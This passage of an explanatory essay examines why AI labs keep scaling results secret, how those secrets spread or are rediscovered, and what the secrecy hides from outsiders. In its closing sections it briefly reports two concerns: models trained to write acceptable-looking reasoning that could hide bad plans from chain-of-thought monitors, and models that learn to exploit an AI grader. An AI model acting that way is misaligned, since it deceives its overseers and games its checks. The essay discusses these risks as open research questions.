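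| Only A publishes | $770 million | $590 million |
| Both publish | $590 million | $590 million |

If two competing labs, A and B, both publish their scaling results, both save money. But whatever B does, publishing doesn't change A's own costs, and it makes B stronger. A lab that cares about its relative position will therefore keep its results private and hope the other publishes. This is a reason to expect labs acting alone to disclose too little, even where everyone would benefit from more disclosure.

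A lab may also misjudge what its rivals know. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the reinforcement learning method behind o1, its first reasoning model. If OpenAI had published the method on that assumption, it could have lost one of its largest advantages. The safest results to disclose are probably those that rivals are known to have found for themselves, but the leading labs would also learn the least from them.

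### People, gossip and chat rooms

People who leave a lab can take its secrets with them, and the labs have been hiring very quickly. OpenAI had slightly more than 1,000 employees when the engineer Calvin French-Owen joined in May 2024. A year later it had over 3,000, about 70% of whom had joined after French-Owen, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*.

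OpenAI tries to limit the damage by compartmentalising, giving each group of staff access only to the information it needs. French-Owen says that nearly all communication was on Slack, a workplace chat service, in separate workspaces with different levels of permission. Engineers could not discuss their projects in detail outside the company. But French-Owen regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to staff. Compartmentalising can also waste compute, because a team that can't see another team's failed experiment may repeat it.

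Buck and Anders think a technical employee still learns more than half of what the chief executive knows that a well-connected outside researcher doesn't. Some of the rest spreads through gossip. Buck, who works outside the labs, often hears about one company from friends at another, and some researchers have volunteered what sounded like important commercial secrets.

Buck estimated that joining a frontier lab would be about as useful as seeing what outsiders will know in 2.5 months. The lab employees Buck asked gave a similar median answer. However, the question was about information that helps make AI go well, which is different from what a competitor needs to train a model. Buck also has unusually good contacts, so a company with fewer in San Francisco would presumably have to wait longer.

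Researchers who change jobs don't always carry secrets from the leading labs to their followers. Epoch AI points out that some people leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction, especially from universities to the big labs. The leaders also pay more, with junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

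Someone can also steal a secret without hiring anyone. In October 2026, thezvi reported that security testers had got into Anthropic's Slack through flaws in other companies' software. A thief with the same access might have been able to read about experiments without touching the company's model files.

### What the courts will protect

California law generally doesn't let employers ban staff from joining a competitor, so companies there depend more on trade-secret law. xAI, Musk's AI company, has found that law hard to use. It sued a former employee in August 2025 and a month later accused OpenAI of stealing its secrets, but the case against OpenAI was thrown out, according to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*.

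Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. On 15 June, she dismissed the new version permanently. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to misappropriate its secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) gives a further reason, that asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li had taken anything.

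Scaling results are poorly protected. Trade-secret law can cover what a person remembers as well as what they copy, but a conversation, unlike a download, usually leaves no record. A new employee who says "we tried that, and it stopped helping at large scale" may have passed on a result worth $20 million, and their former employer would probably never find out.

Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, is about consumer devices, not AI training, but it shows the kind of evidence a company looks for. According to Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*, Apple alleges that one engineer kept a work laptop after leaving and downloaded dozens of confidential files, including a collection of more than 1,000 pages. Apple also alleges that a former vice-president asked job candidates to bring Apple parts to their interviews at OpenAI. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal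 law, a company can be liable if it knowingly accepts or encourages such theft, or benefits from it.

OpenAI denied the allegations and countersued Apple on 27 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, OpenAI says that Apple learned about OpenAI's future devices by rehiring someone who had spent six months there. It also says that 400 people have moved from Apple to OpenAI, and that Apple is using the courts to scare others out of leaving. Whoever wins, such a lawsuit may discourage staff from changing jobs, which would slow the spread of knowledge they can lawfully share as well as stolen secrets.

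### Finding the same thing again

Other labs can also find a secret result by running the same experiments. This seems to have happened with Chinchilla's scaling laws, if Buck and Anders are right that three labs had them before the paper came out. Rosenfeld and colleagues' 2019 formula, published during OpenAI's silence, is also a partial example.

In a recent case from computer science, two labs' discoveries came even closer together. OpenAI and Anthropic separately used AI to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. According to thezvi, both companies dated their result to 16 October 2026. The case shows how quickly two labs with similar tools can reach the same discovery, though it wasn't a scaling result, and confirming a mathematical argument doesn't require a billion-dollar run. If AI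 systems do more of the research on training methods, secrets in that field may also become harder to keep.

Researchers can also work backwards from a finished product. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, making the same point Wiener made about the atomic bomb. Several labs followed o1 with their own reasoning models within months.

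Such a follower can use a different technique with a similar multiplier instead of the original recipe, so a secret can lose its commercial value even if no one else learns it.

### How long the advantage lasts

The cases with known dates suggest that secrets last months rather than years. Hao reported the first case below, and the others come from Buck and Anders.

| What the lab kept private | For how long | How it ended |
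|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's scaling results | about 6 months | OpenAI published a paper |
| GPT-4, after pretraining | about 7 months | OpenAI released the model |
| The work behind o1 | at least 10 months | OpenAI released the model |
| Claude Mythos, after its first internal use | about 1 month | Anthropic published test results |

This list is biased towards short-lived secrets, because a secret has to come out before anyone can say how long it lasted. A technique that a lab found in 2022 and still hides would not be on it. The last three entries record how long outsiders were unaware of a model's abilities. A lab can keep its training methods private for much longer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's.

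A lead of a few months can still be worth a great deal. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A secret that lasts half a year may therefore cover most of the time that a model brings in revenue. Anthropic also warns in its filing that the differences between advanced models may narrow, which would make such leads less profitable.

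Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones. This lag is in performance, so it doesn't directly measure how long secrets last. Followers usually have less compute, which would hold them back even if they knew every technique. But Buck and Anders point out that many open-weight models were trained on the outputs of closed ones, so their developers may be further behind in methods than the models' scores suggest. Nobody outside the labs knows which of these opposing effects is larger.

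Buck and Anders expect insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, because competition forces labs to release models soon after they finish them. OpenAI probably couldn't hold back a leading model for seven months today. But if one lab pulls far ahead, perhaps because its AI speeds up its research, it will have less need to release anything. Its secrets could then last longer, and each month of secrecy would hide more progress.

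### The idea and the cost of carrying it out

A rival lab that learns a secret still has to pay for the computers needed to use it. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and also lacks a technique with a multiplier of 1.3, the leader's effective compute is 13 times the follower's. If the technique leaks, the gap falls to 10 times. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the leak would cut the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level from about 19 months to about 17. A leak to a competitor with as much compute as the leader would remove the whole gap. The same secret therefore matters much more between OpenAI and Google than between OpenAI and MiniMax.

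Copying a method also takes time. Epoch AI considers a hypothetical follower that understands a new method on the day the leader releases a model. The follower still has to train its own model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps improving during that time. In reality, the follower also has to run experiments to work out which parts of the method matter.

Yet open-weight models are about four months behind, whereas the simple arithmetic in my example implies that a follower would be 17 months behind even with no secrets.

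Part of the explanation is that the gap in training compute is smaller than the gap in total spending, because the leaders also use their chips to run experiments and serve customers. Another part is probably distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Distillation lets a lab copy what a rival's model can do without learning how the rival trained it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model into a smaller one.

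Distilled models perform worse than the models they copy, and small ones perform much worse. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters on each token, scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse on others. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

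Keeping scaling results private does nothing to prevent this kind of copying, because the follower learns from the product. A lab could keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers, but would lose some of the revenue that pays for the next training run.

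## What happens when a scaling result is published?

OpenAI published its scaling measurements in January 2020 and described GPT-3, a model built on them, four months later. In March 2022, DeepMind published Chinchilla, which corrected OpenAI's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and text. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its o1 model kept improving with more reinforcement learning, but withheld the method. Other labs changed course after each disclosure, some within months and some only after nearly two years, though it is harder to tell which of them were already planning to do so.

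### Who followed GPT-3

The fullest account is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. For this report, Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours in 2022 studying how models like GPT-3 spread, and consulted about 30 experts.

DeepMind was the first to respond to GPT-3. It finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Naver, a South Korean internet company, brought in supercomputers in October 2020 and announced a Korean-language model with 204 billion parameters in May 2021. AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, announced the 178-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 in August 2021, and Microsoft and Nvidia built MT-NLG, with 530 billion. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, with PaLM.

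The first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, released in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Waiting had made the job much cheaper. Cottier estimates that OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, largely because Meta had newer Nvidia chips. Including experiments and failed runs, the estimated totals are about $6 million for OPT-175B and $49 million for GPT-3.

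Smaller groups could not copy the model even at that price. Cottier was 85% confident that nobody had built such a model in those two years without backing from a machine-learning company worth more than $10 million. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but only reached 20 billion parameters. It copied the training settings from OpenAI's paper because it could not afford to search for its own. Cottier estimates that using published settings saves about 8% of the compute needed to replicate a model. OpenAI had not released its training code, which probably delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks.

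DeepMind and Google needed much less help. Cottier, like Branwen, thinks they already had the means but didn't understand how useful these models were or how predictably they would improve.

DeepMind might have scaled up its language models even without GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, told Cottier that work on larger language models began soon after Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Baidu is a better example of a company that changed its mind. It had not acted on its own 2017 power laws, but in December 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3, it announced a language model with 260 billion parameters.

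Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published neither the scaling laws nor GPT-3, someone else would have discovered one or the other within about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This guess is based mostly on judgement and covers only the first lab to make the discovery. Google needed 18 months even with access to both papers, so the field as a whole could have taken much longer.

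### Copying the mistake

The labs that followed OpenAI also adopted its mistaken advice about how much data to train on. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that most of the large models after GPT-3 were trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3, regardless of their size.

It is possible to estimate what this cost. The corrected version of Chinchilla's formula gives GPT-3 a loss of about 2.01. By the same formula, a model with 41 billion parameters would reach that loss after 780 billion tokens, using 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10^23, or 1.6 times as much. The last column below repeats this calculation for the models that came after it:

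| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute used, relative to the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.6 times |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 times |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.9 times |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.0 times |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 2.9 times |

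These figures are rough because the formula describes DeepMind's text and architecture. Cottier estimated GPT-3's waste at about a factor of 3, using the constants Hoffmann and colleagues originally published.

Kaplan and colleagues' rule favored models that were too large for their training data, and MT-NLG was even larger than the rule recommended. If Microsoft and Nvidia had started from GPT-3 and applied the rule to their larger compute budget, they would have trained about 360 billion parameters on 390 billion tokens. Instead, they trained a much larger model on less text than GPT-3 had used. Perhaps they wanted the largest model, or perhaps they found GPT-3 a more persuasive guide than the formula.

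If OpenAI had not published its results, a lab would have had to measure for itself how best to divide compute between model size and data. It might have found the right division instead of OpenAI's inefficient one, since Rosenfeld and colleagues had published the underlying reasoning in 2019. But without GPT-3, several of these labs would probably not have trained such large models at all.

### Smaller models, more text

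Chinchilla's publication could not help runs that were already planned or under way. BLOOM, an open model that a large research collaboration released in July 2022, had about two training tokens for each parameter. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced in August, had three. Meta then changed course sharply. Nine months after releasing its copy of GPT-3, it released LLaMA, whose largest version had 65 billion parameters and close to Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens to each. Later models went far beyond that ratio, as figures from Epoch AI show:

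| Model | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 379 billion | 2 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 32.5 billion | 18 trillion | 554 |

Meta had a good reason to train Llama 3 70B on ten times as much text as Chinchilla's rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and ignores the cost of running the model afterwards.

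Suppose a lab wants the quality of a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, a 7-billion-parameter model can match it if trained on about 580 billion tokens. The smaller model takes about 20% more compute to train but 46% less to process each token for users. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 330 billion tokens of use, or a billion requests of 330 tokens each. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) analyzes this trade-off in general and recommends smaller models, trained for longer, to any developer that expects around a billion requests.

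The trend has continued in open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the amount of training text per active parameter grew about threefold a year from 2022, and by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio.

Chinchilla started the move to smaller models, but the cost of serving users pushed it much further and might have started it anyway. If OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the better rule, as Buck and Anders report, DeepMind's paper mainly helped companies like Meta. The gain was substantial for a lab still using GPT-3's recipe. The factors of 1.6 to 2.9 in the earlier table equal about four to eight months of growth in training compute, which grows fivefold a year.

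### A curve without a method

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. Two plots showed o1's accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. Both had logarithmic compute axes, but OpenAI did not say how much compute any point represented.

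OpenAI also hid the model's raw chain of thought from users. It wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable, but did not want to show that reasoning directly to users. It also cited "competitive advantage". A rival that could read the full reasoning could have trained its own model on it.

Outsiders had to guess how OpenAI had done it. The following week, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had used step-by-step examples written by people. *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, about four months after o1, showed that a lab could manage without such examples. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason with no human demonstrations in its reinforcement learning.

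The method is fairly simple. At each training step, R1-Zero attempts 32 questions 16 times each. A program checks the answers to mathematics problems and runs the code written for programming problems. Each attempt earns a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning in the required format. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compares the 16 attempts at the same question:

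advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and the format rewards are equal, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

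DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's score on the same AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to o1's. The paper, which DeepSeek later expanded, gives the learning rate and the number of attempts per question. It also gives the point at which DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which caused a jump in performance.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how DeepSeek reached its method, also describes two approaches that failed. DeepSeek tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning but dropped this because it is hard to define a step or judge whether it is correct, and because a model graded by another model learns to exploit the grader. DeepSeek also tried a tree search over possible continuations, which needs a second model to estimate how promising each partial answer is, but found that model too hard to train.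 Other labs could avoid repeating both experiments, although a lab with more compute might have made them work.

On 21 January, just after DeepSeek released R1, The Decoder reported on a second Chinese reasoning model in *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025). *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), submitted on 22 January, describes its developers' own way of scaling up reinforcement learning. The developers could hardly have trained the model in the few days since R1's release, so they must have developed their method separately.

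DeepSeek had published GRPO, a central part of R1's training method, in 2024 before o1 came out, so it might have built something like R1 without OpenAI's announcement. o1 provided evidence that this kind of training was worth running for much longer. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and speculates that o1 took ten times as much.

### Is it enough to know that something can be done?

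In a passage that Branwen quotes in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Norbert Wiener argued that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. He compared this to codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know about a message is that it isn't gibberish. He thought scientific talent and laboratories were so widespread that others anywhere in the world could build an atomic bomb more or less independently within a few years of the United States showing it was possible. By the same reasoning, he would have expected rivals to catch up with o1 quickly.

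Ilya Sutskever thought the missing piece was conviction more than proof. Someone can see proof that a method works and still lack the conviction to bet on it.

The response to GPT-3 in its first months seemed to support Sutskever. Branwen observed remarkably little interest in the paper among researchers. By 26 October 2020, 152 days after it appeared, nobody had announced a comparable model, or even one larger than Microsoft's older, 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Branwen doubted that many organisations would change their approach to research, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

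However, Branwen could only see what labs had made public, and the apparent lack of reaction was partly due to secrecy. DeepMind finished Gopher less than two months after that October date, so it must already have been working on the model. It then said nothing about Gopher for a year, and Cottier estimates that it delayed publication by about nine months, partly to slow wider access to a powerful model. Naver was also setting up its supercomputers that October.

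Branwen was closer to being right about Google, which took a year and a half. A former Google engineer told Cottier that the company clearly had the resources to build a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but that doing so may not have been a priority. This is hard to reconcile with Wiener's argument, unless being halfway to an answer helps only people who want to find it.

How a lab demonstrates a result also seems to affect how quickly others imitate it. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curves had been public since January 2020, but Cottier ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the most important factor that sped up its imitators. From July 2020, OpenAI let selected outsiders try the model. A falling loss curve means little to executives who haven't seen what a model with lower loss can do.

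By 2024 every leading lab had seen scaling work once, was convinced by it, and was looking for the next method that would scale. A plot without numbers was therefore enough to make several of them try to build their own version of o1. Wiener's argument fits that episode well. Another reason it fits 2020 less well is that it assumes many organisations are able to copy a result. In 2020 a few dozen at most could have paid for a model like GPT-3 and found the people to train it.

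A lab can also know that something is possible without knowing how to do it well. The labs that imitated GPT-3 had learned from it that large language models worked, but most of them then used up to three times the compute they needed.

### What publication saves and what it speeds up

Publication let other people find that mistake, and some of the checking took very little compute. For *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce of Microsoft and Jinyeop Song of MIT trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent for the best model size was 0.49, close to Chinchilla's, when they counted all the parameters, and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues had done. By the rule of six, the five runs took about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 chip could do in about a minute at half its peak speed.

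Running this check required knowing how Kaplan and colleagues had counted. If OpenAI had kept its measurements private, it might eventually have found the error itself, but researchers at MIT could not have.

Corrections spread slowly even when everything is public. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still attributes Kaplan's error to measuring models before they had finished training. Hoffmann and colleagues originally gave a similar explanation, but Pearce and Song tested it in 2024, as did Porian and colleagues, and both teams found that it accounted for little of the gap.

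Academics also gained models they could study. Meta let researchers apply for access to OPT's weights, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of them could get it. DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models trained on its outputs, so a university group could work on a reasoning model without paying to train one.

The saving in compute is harder to count as a benefit. A lab that learns Chinchilla's rule can train an equally capable model with less compute, but Amodei says labs usually put such savings into a better model, so the saving and the faster competition are largely the same thing. Whether they are benefits or harms depends on how fast one thinks AI should advance.

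Cottier belongs to the second group. Cottier suggests that OpenAI may have published its 2020 papers earlier than it needed to, and that labs should ask whether they are really in a race to publish. Cottier also recommends that the leading labs privately discuss the risks of disclosing important insights. Cottier estimated a 70% chance that these labs would publish less in future, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report supported this forecast within months.

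Published scaling results have not let open-weight models overtake closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that their average lag has changed little, from around three months in 2025 to four since January 2026. Published recipes may have helped keep the lag small, though distillation has probably helped too.

The balance differs between the three disclosures. GPT-3 probably did the most to speed up competition, because it persuaded companies to build such models when they already had the means. Chinchilla saved followers a lot of compute, but some of the leaders probably learned little from it. OpenAI's o1 announcement drew rivals towards a new method without giving outsiders anything they could check or build on, which is close to the worst combination for anyone who values open science and worries about a race. DeepSeek's paper supplied much of what OpenAI had left out, but by then at least one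 other lab had already worked out its own approach.

### Why some labs still publish their recipes

DeepSeek says it publishes because it wants more people to have access to powerful AI that uses less energy, and because it hopes its models will help researchers understand long chains of reasoning and build better models. These public-spirited reasons may well be sincere, but a company in its position also has practical reasons to publish.

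A lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute is unlikely to build the most capable model, so it loses less by helping others build it. It can compete on price and popularity instead. Epoch AI notes that several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, are Chinese. OpenRouter's rankings overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, because most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through OpenRouter. If a lab has too few chips to serve many customers, releasing the weights lets other companies run the model for those customers.

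A detailed recipe also makes a surprising claim easier to believe. When a little-known lab says it has matched o1 with far less compute, outsiders have reason to be suspicious, but they can try the method if the lab describes the algorithm and its settings. Cottier thinks this credibility helps attract researchers, who like it when others can see and reproduce their work. That matters to a Chinese lab whose American rivals pay junior scientists about twice as much.

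Some companies publish because they make their money from other products. Nvidia released the code for training its Megatron language models but not the trained models. The code helps people train large models on Nvidia's chips, whereas people given a trained model might not have needed to train their own.

Competition can make labs more open as well as more secretive. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and released the weights of ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek as a reason. A company has difficulty charging much for a closed model when a rival is giving away one that is just as good.

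These reasons weaken as a lab gets closer to the frontier. By April 2026, Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, was showing signs of releasing fewer of them openly. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. Less than two years later, Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, and said it would "eventually" offer open versions.

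## What does the secrecy hide from outsiders?

Meta's turn away from openness also shows in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses, such as the size of its main model, the hardware it used for training and where the training text came from. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave Meta 29 points fewer than the year before.

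### What companies have stopped publishing

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41. Mistral lost 37 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the survey. In 2025, Wan and colleagues made some criteria stricter and scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without those four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

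The stricter criteria explain the change in rankings less easily, because they applied to every company. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to give. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that training its model had taken 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP. In 2025 it gave no figure, though it was still one of the three most open companies in the survey.

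According to the summary page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), six companies earned no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture. The six included OpenAI, scored on o3, and Google, scored on Gemini 2.5.

Companies that publish their weights can still score poorly, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did. IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly all of this and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other companies and isn't competing to build the most capable model. The four companies in the survey that sell mainly to other companies earned about five times as many points as the rest for describing what went into their models, perhaps because corporate customers ask more questions.

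### Estimating a hidden number

Anyone who knows a model's parameters and tokens can work out its compute with the rule of six. For most closed models outsiders know neither, so Epoch AI and other analysts start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or each other.

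GPT-4 is a good example because some of the numbers leaked. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 25,000 of them could perform at most 6.4 × 10^25 operations in 95 days. If they averaged a third of that speed, training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

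Nobody outside OpenAI knows the utilisation, though. At 30% for 90 days the estimate is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 50% for 100 days it is 3.4 × 10^25, nearly twice as much. The leak could be wrong, and an error in the number of chips changes the estimate by the same factor. Estimates are much less reliable when there is no leak. Transformer reports that some people put one of xAI's training runs at 10^27 FLOP while others put it closer to 10^26.

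If the hardware is unknown, an analyst can estimate a model's compute from its test scores, by asking how much compute a typical model would need to do as well. This method is much rougher than working from hardware, because Mertens and colleagues found that some models get dozens of times as much from their compute as others. A model that scores well may have had a lot of compute or just a good training recipe. The method also can't show how much compute matters, because its estimates already assume an answer to that question.

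### Had scaling stopped working?

These gaps mattered most in late 2024 and 2025, when people outside the labs were trying to tell whether larger pretraining runs still brought worthwhile gains. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next big model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. A few days later, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied largely on unnamed sources, and Altman replied on X that there was no wall.

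OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people were unimpressed. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI itself probably thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5, released later, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, ending the run of roughly 100-fold increases. This seemed to sceptics to confirm their doubts about scaling.

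You's more mundane explanation was that OpenAI didn't have enough chips. Continuing the old pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, or three months on about 260,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Making each model 100 times larger every two years would require capacity to grow tenfold every year, which You considered unrealistic.

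The other common explanation was that training models to reason gave similar gains for a small fraction of the cost, so it made sense for labs to do that first. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining wasn't dead and was only on hold until reasoning ran into the same diminishing returns.

Both explanations are plausible for GPT-5. They do less to explain GPT-4.5, which did get a larger run and still disappointed people. Its loss may have missed OpenAI's forecast, which would be evidence that the power law was bending. Or the loss may have matched the forecast, but the improvement did little for coding. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%, so a model can meet its forecast and still disappoint its users. It's also possible that something went wrong in the run.

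OpenAI had the measurements to tell these cases apart. It published a loss forecast for GPT-4 but nothing comparable when it released GPT-4.5. Outsiders could test the model but couldn't tell how well it should have performed. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, for example, more than half of GPT-4.5's shortfall disappears if the model used a tenth of the compute they assumed. The loss figures OpenAI released in November 2026 don't settle the matter, because they leave out compute.

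xAI's Grok 4 raised the same problem. It had more pretraining than any earlier model but wasn't clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of CSET thought xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result" without the better techniques its rivals were developing. That may be right, but an outsider who knows neither the techniques nor the compute can't distinguish a poor recipe from a flattening curve.

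According to Transformer, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI data centres in 2025, Alphabet raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion, and OpenAI signed deals that could cost it more than $1 trillion. Many of the investors, electricity companies and governments involved had to judge these plans without seeing a scaling curve.

### What safety researchers miss

People who study AI risks from outside the labs may also be unable to use the model they most need to examine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a model identified only as "Model 2". In mid-July this was Anthropic's most capable model overall, and only the company's own staff could use it. Outside researchers looking for dangerous behaviour at that time had to test an older or weaker model and hope the results carried over to Model 2.

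How much outsiders lose depends on what they are studying. Buck, who put the value of inside information at about two and a half months, doesn't think unpublished architectures and training settings matter much for safety. Most of what researchers know about misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, doesn't depend on such details. On this view, the results of scaling experiments are among the less important things for a safety researcher to see. Buck does say, however, that Chinchilla's scaling laws would have helped people predict AI progress.

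Buck thinks the most important inside knowledge is about safety work: how the labs train current models to behave well, which problems come up, and how they prevent misuse. Buck would also like to know more about how the labs train reasoning models. Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to catch it planning something bad. But training that rewards acceptable-looking final answers may also teach the model to write acceptable-looking reasoning, which would make the chain of thought less reliable for spotting such plans. Outsiders can't tell how strong this effect is without knowing the details of the training. Some lab employees told Buck that what they learned inside had moderately changed their views on misalignment risk, while others said it hadn't made a big difference.

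A two-month delay would also matter more if AI began to speed up AI research. Buck worries that much outside research would then be irrelevant by the time it was finished.

### Are labs withholding safety findings too?

The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects conflicting accounts from current and former staff. French-Owen, the former OpenAI engineer, has written that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished and that the company should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says it publishes most of its research relevant to extinction risk, but that other employees might feel more pressure than Gao does. Steven Adler, who used to work there, met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution.

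Two Anthropic researchers described a freer system, in which teams weigh how useful a paper would be against the work of writing it up. One of them said Anthropic's policy was to publish safety research even when that hurt the company commercially, though it didn't publish everything.

Labs certainly keep some safety research to themselves, but these accounts can't show how much of it they hide for commercial reasons. A busy team may not have the weeks it takes to write a good paper. Some findings would help people break a model's safeguards, and others could make a competitor's model more capable. According to the post, a lab might also hold back a safety technique to be the only company with a safe product, or hide one that it considers too expensive to use. The post presents these as possibilities and labels parts of its argument speculative.

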